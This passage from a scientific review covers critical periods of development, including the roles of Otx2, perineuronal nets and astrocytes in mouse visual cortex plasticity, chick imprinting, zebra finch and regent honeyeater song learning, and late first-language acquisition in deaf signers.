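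PV cells mature partly in response to a protein called Otx2. Proteins of this kind usually switch genes on and off inside the cell that made them. But *Immunoprecipitation and mass spectrometry identify non-cell autonomous Otx2 homeoprotein* reports that the Otx2 gene is inactive in the visual cortex and that the protein comes from elsewhere. Its sources include the retina and the choroid plexus, the tissue that makes the fluid around the brain.

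Bernard and Prochiantz (2016), in *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity*, review experiments on how the protein Otx2 affects the timing of the critical period. The cortex contains hardly any Otx2 before the critical period, and PV cells accumulate it during the period and keep it in adulthood. Mice with about half the usual amount enter the period late. Infusing Otx2 into the cortex makes the period start and end early. *Molecular mechanisms of experience‐dependent maturation in cortical GABAergic inhibition* adds that removing Otx2 from the visual pathway abolishes critical period plasticity.

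Bernard and Prochiantz propose that Otx2 can both open and close the critical period because its effect on PV cells changes as it accumulates. A small amount matures the cells enough to permit plasticity, and a larger amount makes them help suppress it. They acknowledge that nobody has identified the genes through which Otx2 has these effects.

### How closing an eye changes the circuit

Closing an eye initially causes a brief drop in inhibition, which researchers call *disinhibition*. Excitatory neurons in layer 4 normally drive PV cells in the layers above. During the critical period, this drive weakens within about a day of closure, so the PV cells fire less and the pyramidal neurons they inhibit become easier to excite.

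Zheng, Salinas and colleagues (2021), in *Host interneurons mediate plasticity reactivated by embryonic inhibitory cell transplantation*, measured the first step in mice aged 26 to 28 days. They gave PV cells a protein that glows when a cell is active and filmed them through a microscope while the mice saw moving patterns. After one eye had been closed for a day, fewer PV cells responded to it, and those that did responded about half as strongly on average. Extra neuregulin-1, a protein that regulates how easily PV cells fire, prevented the significant decline, although that comparison used only two or three mice.

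Disinhibition allows excitatory synapses to change. Signals from the open eye can now make pyramidal neurons fire more readily, which favours that eye's synapses under Hebb's rule. *Factors that Initiate and Terminate Critical Periods* (Hensch, 2018) describes the order of events. Responses to the closed eye decline first, and then responses to the open eye grow, at a slower rate. Within two days, enzymes begin to break down some of the material between cells. Dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry most excitatory synapses, become more mobile, and some disappear. If the eye stays closed, axons from the thalamus, which contains the relay nucleus, also shrink or spread, as in the monkeys described earlier.

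Plasticity requires mature inhibition, yet it begins with a loss of inhibition. One possible explanation is that PV cells must first become strong enough for a fall in their activity to make a difference. A mouse without GAD65 may have too little inhibition to lose. Another is that PV cells sharpen the timing of spikes, on which Hebbian changes depend. Both explanations fit the experiments so far, but none of those experiments tests one against the other.

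### Giving adults young inhibitory cells

If PV cells mature on their own timetable, then transplanting immature ones into an older brain should start a new critical period. Experimenters have tested this by taking cells from the part of a mouse embryo that produces many of the cortex's inhibitory neurons and injecting them into the visual cortex of adult mice. Closing one eye about 35 days later shifts ocular dominance, as it does in young mice. By then the transplanted cells are as old as a mouse's own cells are at the peak of its normal critical period.

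After a day of deprivation, the recipient's own PV cells lost responsiveness, as PV cells do in young mice. This did not happen in adults without transplants or in adults given inhibitory cells from a different part of the embryo. The transplanted cells did not lose their responses, although Zheng and colleagues had expected them to repeat in the adult what they would have done in the donor.

The recordings from transplanted cells are weak evidence for a negative result, since they included 15 cells before deprivation and eight after it. Two further experiments strengthen the conclusion. Suppressing the transplanted cells during four days of eye closure did not prevent the shift. Deleting the neuregulin-1 receptor from the recipient's PV cells prevented the shift, but deleting the receptor from the transplanted cells did not. The young cells therefore seem to make the adult's own PV cells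 respond to deprivation as they did in youth. The age of the transplanted cells predicts when plasticity returns, but how they affect the older cells is unknown.

### Brakes on adult plasticity

Some plasticity survives the closure of the critical period. According to Hensch, ocular dominance can still shift in adults, but more slowly, less far, and only after longer deprivation. Layer 4 loses its plasticity earlier than the layers above and below it.

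Inhibition appears to cause part of this decline. *Visual Cortex Plasticity* describes a lower threshold of inhibition at which plasticity begins and an upper threshold at which it ends. Huang and colleagues found evidence for the upper threshold in slices of cortex from mice aged 23 to 26 days. They stimulated the fibres that enter the cortex from below and recorded in layer 3. A burst of stimulation strengthened later responses by about 22 per cent in slices from ordinary mice, but by only about 1 per cent in slices from mice with extra BDNF. When they blocked GABA receptors around the recording site in slices from the BDNF mice, the burst strengthened responses by 38 per cent. The synapses could still change, but inhibition had been preventing them from doing so.

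Drugs that reduce inhibition can also reopen the critical period in adults. Diazepam, which strengthens inhibition, can have the opposite effect. *The disorganized visual cortex in reelin-deficient mice is functional* reports that it blocked the ocular dominance shift that seven days of eye closure would otherwise cause in normal adult mice. Diazepam therefore starts plasticity when the cortex has very little inhibition, but blocks it when there is already plenty.

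A "brake" is a molecule or structure that actively limits plasticity in the mature brain. The best-known brake is the *perineuronal net*, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around some neurons, mainly PV cells, as the critical period ends. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues injected the visual cortex of adult rats with chondroitinase ABC, an enzyme that digests sugar chains in the nets. Closing one eye then shifted ocular dominance, as it would have in a young rat. This implied that the adult cortex could still reorganise, which changed how biologists think about the closure of the critical period.

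Dissolving the nets with an enzyme did not show how they restrain plasticity. They may obstruct the growth of new connections, or help PV cells to fire rapidly by regulating the ions around them. They also capture Otx2, which promotes the building and upkeep of nets, so each helps maintain the other throughout life. Bernard and Prochiantz report that the enzyme reduces the amount of Otx2 inside PV cells as well as breaking up the nets. When experimenters infused adult mice with a short peptide that competes with Otx2 for binding sites, the nets thinned, ocular dominance became plastic and mice with amblyopia recovered visual acuity. *A Mouse Model for Conditional Secretion of Specific Single-Chain Antibodies* describes a similar reopening after researchers reduced Otx2 production in the choroid plexus, far from the cortex. Part of the effect of dissolving the nets could therefore come from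 the loss of Otx2.

Evidence from transplanted cells also counts against a simple rule in which a PV cell's perineuronal net ends plasticity as soon as it forms. If nets worked this way, transplanted PV cells should acquire them mostly after the critical period that the transplant opens has passed. *Precocious deposition of perineuronal nets on Parvalbumin inhibitory neurons* found that the nets formed early. But if plasticity after a transplant depends on the recipient's own PV cells, nets on the new cells may matter little.

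Other brakes work at different places in the circuit:

- **The Nogo receptor** responds to molecules in perineuronal nets and in myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates many axons. Mice without the receptor keep critical period plasticity as adults and recover visual acuity after long deprivation without treatment. Hensch reports that removing it from PV cells alone is enough, while Gorzek and Trachtenberg report the same for excitatory neurons in layer 4. Those neurons drive PV cells, so both results may concern the connection that weakens when an eye closes.
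- **Lynx1** is a protein that dampens the response of some receptors to acetylcholine, a chemical that the brain releases in greater amounts during alertness. It appears in the visual cortex as the critical period closes. Mice that lack it can recover acuity after deprivation at any age, and so can mice given a drug that slows the breakdown of acetylcholine.
- **PSD-95** is a protein inside excitatory synapses. It helps to turn "silent" synapses, which have too few of the right receptors to work under ordinary conditions, into functioning ones. Reducing it in adult mice creates more silent synapses and restores the rapid, juvenile form of plasticity.

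Inhibitory currents did not change in the PSD-95 experiment, so plasticity can return through a change in excitatory synapses alone, even though many other brakes act on PV cells.

According to Gorzek and Trachtenberg, the critical period closes mainly at the synapses where axons from the thalamus reach the cortex. NMDA receptors at these synapses respond to glutamate by letting in calcium, which can start a lasting change in the synapse. Visual experience gradually removes these receptors, but synapses between cortical neurons remain plastic. The basic responses that later processing depends on would then become permanent, while the rest of the cortex could keep learning.

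As the cortex matures, NMDA receptors gain a component called NR2A, which shortens the flow of calcium. This change does not close the critical period, although several researchers had suggested that it did. Hensch describes mice that lacked NR2A and so kept the longer, juvenile currents. Their ocular dominance still shifted only within the usual period, and it shifted less than normal. The result does not rule out the loss of whole receptors at one set of synapses as the cause of closure.

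### Light, a stress hormone and astrocytes

Astrocytes are star-shaped cells that surround synapses and blood vessels and help keep neurons supplied. Earlier work suggested that they help close critical periods as they mature, and that transplanting immature ones can restore plasticity to an adult cortex. In *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity*, Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues (2026) found a signal that drives this maturation.

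Researchers compared mice reared normally with mice reared in the dark at five ages from day 7 to day 35. In 70,907 cells from the visual cortex, they measured which genes were active and which stretches of DNA were open. In neurons, light mainly affected DNA sites that respond to the cells' own activity. In astrocytes, the most affected sites were those that bind the glucocorticoid receptor. This protein is inactive until a stress hormone attaches to it, then enters the nucleus and switches genes on.

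The main hormone of this kind in mice is corticosterone. Its level in the blood rose around day 14, when the eyes open, and rearing in the dark reduced the rise (nine mice per condition). At the same age, light caused the hormone's receptor to attach to 6,274 sites in the astrocytes' DNA. Most other cells in the cortex also contain the receptor, but it attached to far fewer sites in their DNA. Gegenhuber and colleagues suggest that astrocytes take up the hormone first because they wrap around blood vessels.

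Next they used a virus to delete the receptor from astrocytes in newborn mice. By day 21 these astrocytes filled less space and sent fewer fine branches among the surrounding neurons. About half of the genes whose activity normally changes as astrocytes mature depended on the receptor for that change. Genes involved in axon growth also became more active in excitatory neurons, and at day 35 the nets around PV cells were thinner (five mice without the receptor, six controls).

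By contrast, dark-reared mice given the hormone corticosterone at day 14 had denser nets one and two weeks later, though still less dense than those of light-reared mice. Adult mice also need the receptor to maintain their nets. Three weeks after the experimenters deleted it from the adults' astrocytes, the nets had thinned (five mice in each group).

To test plasticity, they deleted the receptor from mice aged 30 to 40 days, waited for the virus to take effect, and closed one eye for three or four days. That is too short to shift ocular dominance in a normal adult, and it produced no shift in the four control mice. In the five mice without the receptor, responses to the closed eye weakened and responses to the open eye grew. Another five mice without the receptor and five controls kept both eyes open and showed no difference, so the deletion alone had not altered ocular dominance.

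The groups were small. When Gegenhuber and colleagues treated each mouse as one observation, the deprived mice without the receptor differed clearly from the deprived controls (p = 0.007) but only just from the undeprived mice without it (p = 0.0496). The mice were injected at 30 to 40 days old, when the critical period is ending, so in some of them the deletion may have kept the period from closing fully instead of reopening it. The recordings measured how neurons responded, not how well the mice could see.

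The experiments also did not establish how the astrocytes restrain plasticity. The currents that PV cells produced in pyramidal neurons were normal in mice that had lacked the receptor since birth, although thinner nets might be expected to weaken inhibition. PV cells made fewer synapses onto some of these neurons, and the remaining synapses may have compensated. Gegenhuber and colleagues say that the pathway "may contribute" to closure, and that the link from astrocytes to the neurons' growth genes needs more functional evidence. In human tissue, they found that the receptor's binding sites become more accessible as astrocytes mature, which suggests a similar process but does not demonstrate one. They have not tested whether early-life stress changes when the critical period closes.

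Even so, the result helps explain why darkness delays closure as well as onset. Light at eye opening strengthens inhibition, and on the standard account this starts the critical period about a week later. The same light raises levels of the hormone that matures astrocytes and helps build the nets. If both findings hold, the process that ends the critical period is under way before the period begins.

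### Does the period really open?

Gorzek and Trachtenberg's claim that the critical period closes but never opens requires a different explanation for the experiments on inhibition.

In the young cortex, excitation seems to strengthen along with inhibition, although the standard account often describes inhibition as too weak for the level of excitation. Gorzek and Trachtenberg cite recordings from living mice in which the ratio of excitation to inhibition was the same at eye opening as at days 21 to 28. Slices of cortex from mice too young for the critical period also showed no imbalance. In ferrets, *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reports that the activity of inhibitory and excitatory neurons is closely matched even before visual experience begins.

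In their view, inhibition *consolidates* changes that experience has already made. Deprivation briefly removes inhibition, excitatory synapses rearrange themselves, and inhibition then returns and stabilises the result. This agrees well with disinhibition and with the effect of diazepam in adults. It also fits the clearest finding in the BDNF mice, which is that their critical period ended early.

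Some researchers doubt that diazepam and BDNF start the normal critical period early. Mice given either one early do not develop the usual binocular neurons with complex responses, and diazepam at the doses used delays the sharpening of responses to the ipsilateral eye. A treatment that disrupts development in these ways might shift ocular dominance without starting the normal critical period. This is a serious criticism of the experiments that bring the period forward, but it does not explain why weakening inhibition should prevent a shift.

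The mice without GAD65 are therefore the hardest case for the consolidation view. Their ocular dominance did not shift at all until they received diazepam. If inhibition only stabilised changes, a cortex with too little of it should change easily, but the changes should not last. Gorzek and Trachtenberg could reply that disinhibition requires some inhibition to remove, but they would then be conceding that inhibition must reach a certain strength before one important kind of plasticity can occur.

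A constant ratio of excitation to inhibition does not rule out such a threshold either. Both could double while their ratio stayed the same, and PV cells might then be strong enough for their silence to have an effect. Moreover, inhibitory currents in the BDNF mice grew without a matching rise in excitatory ones.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg suggest that transplanted PV cells lose excitatory input when an eye closes, as young PV cells normally do, and so reduce inhibition in the adult cortex. Zheng and colleagues' recordings contradict this explanation, because the recipient's own PV cells lost their responses. But the recordings support the broader idea that a temporary fall in PV cell activity allows the cortex to change.

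Those who argue that the critical period has a real opening can also cite visual acuity. If the onset were only an artefact of the ocular dominance index, closing an eye before it should still damage vision. Hensch reports that in mice the lasting loss of acuity follows the same timetable as the shift in ocular dominance, and that closing the eye too early causes no such loss. But testing acuity through the deprived eye could miss the early harm that Gorzek and Trachtenberg describe, which affects responses to the eye that stayed open.

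The evidence therefore supports an opening for one process, the rapid loss of a closed eye's influence, more strongly than for plasticity in general. Experiments on mice without GAD65 could help to test the broader claim. If closing an eye during the first week after eye opening disrupted the matching of the two eyes as much in these mice as in normal ones, that form of plasticity would not need mature inhibition.

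## How do young birds learn whom to follow and what to sing?

Light helps to time the critical period in the visual cortex. In young birds, researchers can also ask whether learning one particular thing ends such a period. A newly hatched chick learns to recognise its mother within a few days, and a young male zebra finch learns a song from an adult within a few weeks. Both can affect behaviour long afterwards, including the choice of a mate.

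### Lorenz's claims about imprinting

Lorenz claimed that imprinting happens only in a brief period, cannot be undone, and needs no reward. A gosling does not have to receive food or warmth from whatever it follows.

The claim about reward has held up best. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, describes chicks that spent 15 minutes near a rotating, lit red box or blue cylinder and two days later still preferred the object they had seen. But learning by mere exposure also happens outside imprinting. Chicks also learned the pattern on the walls of their pen by living there. When experimenters later rewarded them for approaching a new pattern instead, these chicks learned to tell the two apart faster than chicks that had never seen the first one.

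Chicks usually imprint within 24 to 48 hours of hatching, but this period lasts a few days longer if they have no suitable object to imprint on, according to *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*.

A longer first exposure can make the attachment harder for later experience to weaken. In one of McCabe's examples, chicks trained for 15 minutes and chicks trained for an hour had equally strong preferences the next day. The experimenters then showed half of each group the other object. This weakened the original preference, but less in the chicks trained for an hour, a difference that had not shown up in the first test.

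Chicks keep learning after they start to follow. After a brief exposure to an object, they at first prefer objects slightly different from it, and they come to strongly prefer the familiar one only after further exposure. The early preference for slight novelty may help a chick learn what its mother looks like from other angles and in other light.

### Inborn preferences

A chick can imprint on a box, but at first it prefers some objects to others. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, found that newly hatched chicks approach red objects and large ones. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* adds to this list face-like shapes, objects that start moving by themselves, and "biological motion", the movement pattern of a walking animal.

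Chicks reared in the dark also prefer a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, to an artificial object. This preference appears only if they get some stimulation, but the stimulation can be nonspecific, such as being picked up and put in a running wheel. The head and neck attract them, and the preference is so broad that they will approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which preys on chickens.

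According to McCabe, these inborn preferences direct the chick towards animals, and imprinting then teaches it to recognise a particular one. The two processes seem to use different mechanisms, since a toxin that impairs imprinting leaves the preference for the jungle fowl intact. The two processes also interact. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* (2018), Miura, Aoki and colleagues report that imprinting on a rotating red toy can bring out a preference for an animation of a walking chick, but only in the first few days after hatching.

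### Where the memory forms

Gabriel Horn and colleagues at Cambridge traced imprinting to a small region of the chick's forebrain, now called the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM) and formerly the IMHV. They first noticed that in chicks that had learned more, this region made more RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within the cell. Removing the region from both sides of the brain before training prevented imprinting, and the researchers detected no other effects on behaviour.

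Another experiment put information into the IMM artificially, by stimulating it with electrical pulses at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second for a total of five hours. When the chicks later saw flashing lights, they approached the one that flashed at the same rate as the pulses they had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain did not have this effect.

The memory remains fragile for hours. In another experiment, chicks trained on the red box either rested in darkness from the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began, or spent those hours in a wheel that turned about every half hour to keep them awake. The groups then swapped conditions for six hours. On a scale where 50 means no preference and 100 means approaching only the familiar object, the chicks that rested first averaged about 85 and the others about 56. Both groups had the same opportunity to rest overall, so the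 timing of rest must have mattered.

### A hormone that opens the period

Yamaguchi, Aoki and colleagues (2012), in *Thyroid hormone determines the start of the sensitive period of imprinting*, found that a thyroid hormone controls when chicks can imprint. The thyroid gland releases thyroxine, which an enzyme in the brain's blood vessels converts into a more active form, T3. T3 in a chick's brain peaks around hatching and falls to a low level by day 5. Training a one-day-old chick raised its brain T3 to 1.7 times the level in untrained chicks. Drugs that block the conversion impaired imprinting.

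Chicks kept in the dark and then trained with a yellow Lego block imprinted on it during the first three days but not on day 4. An injection of the hormone T3 half an hour before training made them imprint on day 4 and on day 6. The same dose given after training had no effect, so the hormone had affected learning and not just how the chicks behaved in the test. Caffeine did not make them imprint either, which counts against a general effect of arousal.

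On days 8 and 10, T3 given just before training no longer helped. But if chicks received T3 on day 4 and went back into the dark without training, they could imprint on day 8. The hormone must have a lasting effect, which Yamaguchi and colleagues call "memory priming". Imprinting itself had a similar effect. Chicks trained with a yellow block on day 1 could imprint on a red one on day 4, when untrained chicks could not, and they still remembered the yellow one. Either T3 or imprinting on day 1 also helped chicks learn a different task on day 4, pecking at beads of the right colour.

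Most of the groups contained between 5 and 18 chicks, but the results are consistent and show that the hormone T3 can temporarily reopen a closed period for imprinting. They do not explain the final closure, after which T3 no longer works. Inhibition may contribute to that closure, as in the visual cortex. McCabe cites experiments in which blocking one type of GABA receptor in the IMM on day 4 extended the imprinting period.

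### How imprinting can end itself

Behavioural researchers had already proposed how imprinting could end without a timer. As a chick learns what its mother looks like, it also becomes able to recognise that other things are unfamiliar, and it starts to avoid them. It therefore misses the exposure it would need to form another attachment, even if its brain could still form one. This would be a case of entrenchment, and it explains why a chick that has met no suitable object stays ready to imprint for longer.

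Two results from the thyroid experiments fit this account poorly. Chicks that had seen nothing still lost the ability to imprint by day 4, although they had no familiar object to compare others with. Chicks that had imprinted early were also more able to imprint on something new, whereas the account predicts they would be less able.

The second result may be less of a contradiction than it seems. The chicks lived in the dark between the two training sessions, and the second session took place in a chamber with the new object. A chick in a farmyard can run from a strange object back to its mother, so it may never stay near the object long enough to learn. Avoidance could therefore end imprinting in ordinary life even while the brain could still imprint on something new. The first result is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that ageing eventually closes the period even if experience has not.

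### From parent to mate

Lorenz reported that birds reared by people sometimes courted people when they grew up. In this process, called *sexual imprinting*, early experience forms a preference that the bird cannot express until it matures.

As adults, male Japanese quail preferred females that looked slightly different from the birds they had grown up with, and quail of both sexes preferred first cousins to the individuals they had been reared with. Such a preference may limit inbreeding while still leading birds to mate with their own species.

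Domestic chickens show a similar preference, but not if experimenters damage the IMM, the region that stores the early memory, shortly after hatching. This links the IMM to sexual imprinting. It is weaker evidence that the adult preference depends on what the IMM stored in the first days, because the damage is permanent and could also affect how the adult recognises other birds.

### Memorising a tutor

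Song is a clearer example of early learning that is used later, because a young zebra finch memorises a song before it can sing it. Only males sing. *Chromatin Profiling Reveals Distinct Male and Female Trajectories for Developmental Learning Potential* (Kunzelman, Batistuzzo and London, 2025) puts the period for memorising the song of an adult "tutor", usually the father, between days 30 and 65 after hatching.

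Practice begins during the same period but lasts longer. *Statistical learning in songbirds* describes its course. At about day 30, a male starts to produce "subsong", a soft babble of syllables with no fixed length or pitch. Distinct syllable types begin to emerge at about day 50. By about day 100, after the bird has sung roughly a million syllables, its song has settled into a fixed sequence that it keeps for life.

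During practice, the bird compares its own singing with its memory of the tutor's song. Males separated from their fathers at day 40, when they are still babbling, can later develop a good copy of the father's song. Todd Roberts and colleagues tested the role of this memory more directly by creating part of one artificially. According to a Bordeaux Neurocampus commentary, they used light to activate the connections from a hearing area to HVC, a region that helps control singing. The length of the light pulses influenced the length of the syllables the birds later sang, even in birds that had no living tutor.

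Females also form memories of song and use them to choose mates. *Neurogenomic insights into the behavioral and vocal development of the zebra finch* reports that hearing their fathers' songs early in life shapes females' lasting preferences. It is less certain that females have a period for learning song as sharply limited as that of males.

### What makes the young bird receptive

Young finches stop memorising songs even though adult males in the colony still sing all day. Kunzelman and colleagues looked for changes in the hearing part of the forebrain just before the main period of memorisation starts. They counted stretches of DNA carrying a chemical mark of active gene control. Males had about 61,000 such stretches at day 23 and about 51,000 at day 30, whereas females showed no significant change. This indicates that the male brain is being reorganised before the period starts, but it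 does not establish that these changes make males ready to learn. The study also had only three samples for each age and sex, each combining tissue from three birds.

The mTOR pathway is a chain of signals inside cells that helps regulate how synapses change and how memories become stable. In *Bidirectional manipulation of mTOR signaling disrupts socially mediated vocal learning*, Ahmadiantehrani and London (2017) used drugs to raise or lower the pathway's activity in the brain's hearing area during young males' daily tutoring sessions with an adult. Either change made the birds copy the adult's song poorly. According to UChicago News, they still sang sounds typical of their species and could mimic some elements of the tutor's song, but their own songs were shorter and simpler and did not reproduce the tutor's structure.

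Learning therefore seems to require an intermediate level of mTOR activity. However, the birds whose mTOR activity was raised also spent less time close to the tutor, and may have learned less for that reason. The pathway also matters in chicks. *Regulation of filial imprinting and structural plasticity by mTORC1 in newborn chickens* found that imprinting activates it in the brain regions that store what the chick sees and hears.

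### Learning that closes its own window

Male zebra finches that have never heard a tutor can learn from one until a later age than males reared normally. Some of the brain changes that depend on experience also don't appear on time. *Hemispheric dominance in HVC is experience-dependent in juvenile male zebra finches* reports that HVC normally becomes more active on the left side than on the right in young males, but not in those that grow up without adult song.

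Late tutoring can still alter the brain. In *Auditory experience-dependent cortical circuit shaping for memory formation*, Yanagihara and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016) kept males away from song until they were 53 to 62 days old, then housed each with an adult for two weeks. A few neurons in a hearing area came to respond selectively to that adult's song. In *Self-organization of songbird neural sequences during social isolation*, isolated males also took up new syllables after late tutoring, although reviewers noted that an early version of the study had not shown that these syllables were copied from the tutor.

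Recordings from HVC suggest how learning could close the period. In 2016, neuroscientists at New York University played the tutor's song to awake birds while recording from the HVC neurons that send commands towards the vocal muscles. The song made 13 of 29 neurons fire in young birds but none of 24 in adults. When they blocked inhibition in adults, the neurons responded again, which showed that the signal from the hearing areas still reached them but inhibition had been suppressing its effect.

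The strength and precision of this inhibition depended on how well a bird had copied the song, not on its age. The researchers tested this link with an artificial tutor that sang one syllable, A, four times in a row. Once a young male had learned it, they changed the song to ABAB. While the bird could sing A but not yet B, inhibition acted mainly during A. Once it had mastered both syllables, inhibition acted equally during both.

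Mastering a part of the song thus seems to protect that part from further change, while the tutor can still influence the unfinished parts. A male that has never heard a tutor has no finished parts to protect, which would help explain why isolation keeps the critical period open. But learning cannot be the whole explanation, because the tutor's song failed to make these neurons fire even in adults that had copied it badly. Some other process, perhaps linked to age, must also suppress the response.

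*Vocal learning promotes patterned inhibitory connectivity* (Miller, Cheung and Brainard, 2017) examined the area that receives HVC's commands in a related species, the Bengalese finch. After learning, inhibitory connections there were fewer and weaker overall, but more selective about which neurons they linked, so inhibition does not increase everywhere in the song system.

Heim, Mendoza and colleagues tested whether inhibition in HVC keeps an adult's song fixed (*Disinhibition enables vocal repertoire expansion after a critical period*, 2024). They used light to silence inhibitory neurons there each time an adult male heard an unfamiliar song, 200 times a day for four weeks. Each of the six birds added two to seven syllables to its song, while the four control birds added none. The original syllables did not change.

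However, the new syllables resembled the song the birds had been hearing even less than they resembled the birds' own older syllables, so they were not copies. Releasing inhibition had made adult song changeable again without restoring the ability to learn from a tutor. To imitate a tutor, a juvenile may need something more, such as a receptive hearing area or a live adult to interact with.

Other songbirds can learn new songs throughout their lives. Canaries can change their songs from year to year, and starlings keep adding new sounds as adults. Learning by imitation therefore doesn't have to fix a bird's song early in life, and species differ in how long they can keep learning.

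### What happens to song without a model

A zebra finch that never hears an adult still sings, but its song is abnormal. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages* describes this "isolate song" as more variable than normal song, with longer syllables that the bird often repeats many times.

In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (2009), Fehér, Wang and colleagues used isolates, birds raised without hearing adult males sing, as tutors. The isolates' pupils imitated their songs but altered the abnormal features. For example, pupils copied normal numbers of syllable repeats faithfully, but reduced the number when an isolate repeated a syllable too often. The pupils then tutored other birds, and small changes accumulated until the songs were close to those of wild birds after three or four generations. This happened both in one-to-one tutoring and in a colony.

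Young finches must therefore have some bias of their own in how they learn songs. This bias is too weak for a bird without a model to develop a normal song in its lifetime, but its effect becomes visible as birds copy each other's songs over generations.

Recovery may be slow or incomplete when young birds have no suitable adults to copy. The regent honeyeater is an Australian songbird with fewer than 250 left in the wild. Zookeepers founded a captive population from nestlings in 1995 and housed young males together during the period when they learn to sing. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) reports that these males learned from one another and grew up singing a warble unlike any wild song.

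The researchers tried to teach young birds in the zoo population a song from the wild population of the Blue Mountains. The juveniles did not learn it from recordings alone, in either large or small groups. A single wild male also failed to teach it to a group of 13 juveniles, the oldest of which had by then gone two and a half months without a tutor. Juveniles did learn the song in groups of four or five with one or two adult tutors, and could then teach it to the next year's young. After three years, 32 males, or 42 per cent of those in the zoo population, sang songs that statistical tests could not distinguish from the wild song.

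Either crowding or the late introduction of the tutor could explain why the large group failed, because the experiment did not separate the two. Even the untutored control birds sang more like wild birds than earlier zoo birds had. Appleby and colleagues suggest that the larger captive population or being housed closer to adults may have helped, so some recovery might have occurred without tutors.

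Some songbirds do learn from recordings. Mennill and colleagues (2018) used loudspeakers in the territories of wild Savannah sparrows to play songs with distinctive features to five successive groups of young birds. The sparrows learned some of these songs and passed them on to later generations. Whether they learned a song depended partly on when they heard it. This was the first experimental evidence of such an effect in wild birds.

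What young honeyeaters hear may affect whether they breed at all. Most zoo-bred birds released so far have failed to pair with wild mates, and zoo-bred females prefer the zoo males' abnormal song to the wild one. The females in the tutoring experiments heard the wild song while young, but nobody has yet tested whether this changed their preference. The full Blue Mountains song has almost disappeared from the wild, where most males now sing a version with half as many syllables.

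## Is there a critical period for human language?

Biologists can raise a finch without song and introduce a tutor later, but they may not do the equivalent to a child. Evidence about people comes instead from natural differences in when exposure to a language starts or stops. Researchers can test whether people must start a first language early by studying deaf people who first encounter a language they can perceive in late childhood or adolescence. They can test the same claim for second languages by studying immigrants and students, who start at every age. Some children stop hearing their first language altogether when a family abroad adopts them, which lets researchers test whether early exposure leaves a trace after it stops.

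The modern debate began with Eric Lenneberg, who argued in 1967 that language development depends on the maturing brain. Mayberry and Kluender (2017) set out his evidence in *Rethinking the critical period for language*. Children learn language in stages, much as they learn to walk. They recover language after brain damage better than adults do, and they can pick up a second language from exposure alone without a lasting accent. Language development in children with cognitive impairments seems to stop around puberty, and deafness harms speech more the earlier it begins. Lenneberg thought that the critical period closes when one half of the brain becomes dominant for language. He wrongly placed this change at puberty, which left open both when the period closes and why.

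### Learning a first language late

More than 90 per cent of deaf children are born into hearing families. Many of them cannot hear enough speech to learn it, and lip-reading helps little because the tongue forms most speech sounds out of sight. If nobody around them signs, they may not encounter a language they can fully perceive until years later, at school. Deaf infants whose parents sign acquire a language such as American Sign Language (ASL) much as hearing infants acquire speech.

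In 1991, Rachel Mayberry and colleagues asked deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for at least 20 years to repeat long, complex sentences. Accuracy fell steadily with age of acquisition, which ranged from birth to 13, and did not depend on how long the person had been signing.

That decline alone could have reflected the difficulty anyone has when starting a language late. Mayberry therefore compared two groups who had begun ASL at the same ages and used it for at least 20 years. One group had become deaf between the ages of 8 and 12, so they already spoke English. The other had been born deaf and reported knowing hardly any language before ASL. The group that already knew English repeated ASL sentences almost as well as people who had signed from birth, while the other group did badly.

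A later experiment tested people's English. Deaf people who had signed from birth and hearing people who had grown up with Urdu, Spanish, German or French all did nearly as well as native speakers, though they had learned English at school. Deaf people who had little exposure to language in early childhood did well on simple sentences but performed at chance on complex ones.

Entrenchment cannot explain these results. If an established first language were the main obstacle to learning another, people without one should have been the best late learners, but they were the worst. A general shutdown of language learning at a certain age cannot explain the results either, because it should have hurt both groups equally. Mayberry and Kluender conclude that early experience of some language, signed or spoken, builds a capacity for learning later languages. This resembles the experience-expectant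 development described earlier.

Adolescents who are learning a first language start quickly but do not seem to progress to complex grammar. Shawna, Cody and Carlos, three deaf adolescents who began ASL at about 14 with little or no earlier language, learned their first signs faster than infants do and soon combined them in pairs. Maria and Marcus, who started at 12 and 13, still understood ASL sentences poorly when a researcher tested them seven years after the original study of the two.

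People who learn their first language late can remain inconsistent in how they order words, even in simple sentences. Miles, Hatrak and colleagues (2024), in *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language*, showed line drawings of simple events to 17 people who had signed from birth and 11 who had started between the ages of 9 and 21. ASL's basic order is subject, verb, object. When the drawing showed a person acting on an object, such as a girl eating a cookie, native signers either left out the object or put it last. Late signers put the object before the verb in 28 per cent of their descriptions, and one person used different orders for different pictures. Everyone also copied model ASL sentences between pictures. Native signers then used the modelled structure in 80.5 per cent of their own descriptions, and late signers in 31.8 per cent.

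Miles and colleagues suggest that the late signers may have kept habits from *homesign*, the gestures that deaf children invent to communicate with hearing relatives. Nobody had recorded their childhood gestures, so this remains a guess. The evidence is also limited because only three of the pictures showed a person acting on an object, and the groups differed in more than age of acquisition. Nine of the 11 late signers grew up outside the United States with little or no special schooling. The article gives two different averages for the late signers' experience of ASL, 19.8 years and 10.4 years, both far below the native signers' 30. In a 1990 study by Elissa Newport, late learners with at least 30 years of ASL handled basic word order as well as native signers but had trouble with complex verb forms. Long practice may therefore eventually correct word order, but apparently not the rest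 of the grammar.

Late learners also produce individual signs less accurately. A sign consists of a handshape, a movement, a location and a palm orientation, and changing one of these can change the meaning, as swapping one consonant does in speech. *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition* (Nielson and Mayberry, 2025) tested 63 deaf adults who had begun ASL between birth and age 14. Late learners told real signs from invented ones as well as early learners did, but when participants copied signs, the odds of an error rose by roughly 10 per cent for each year of delay.

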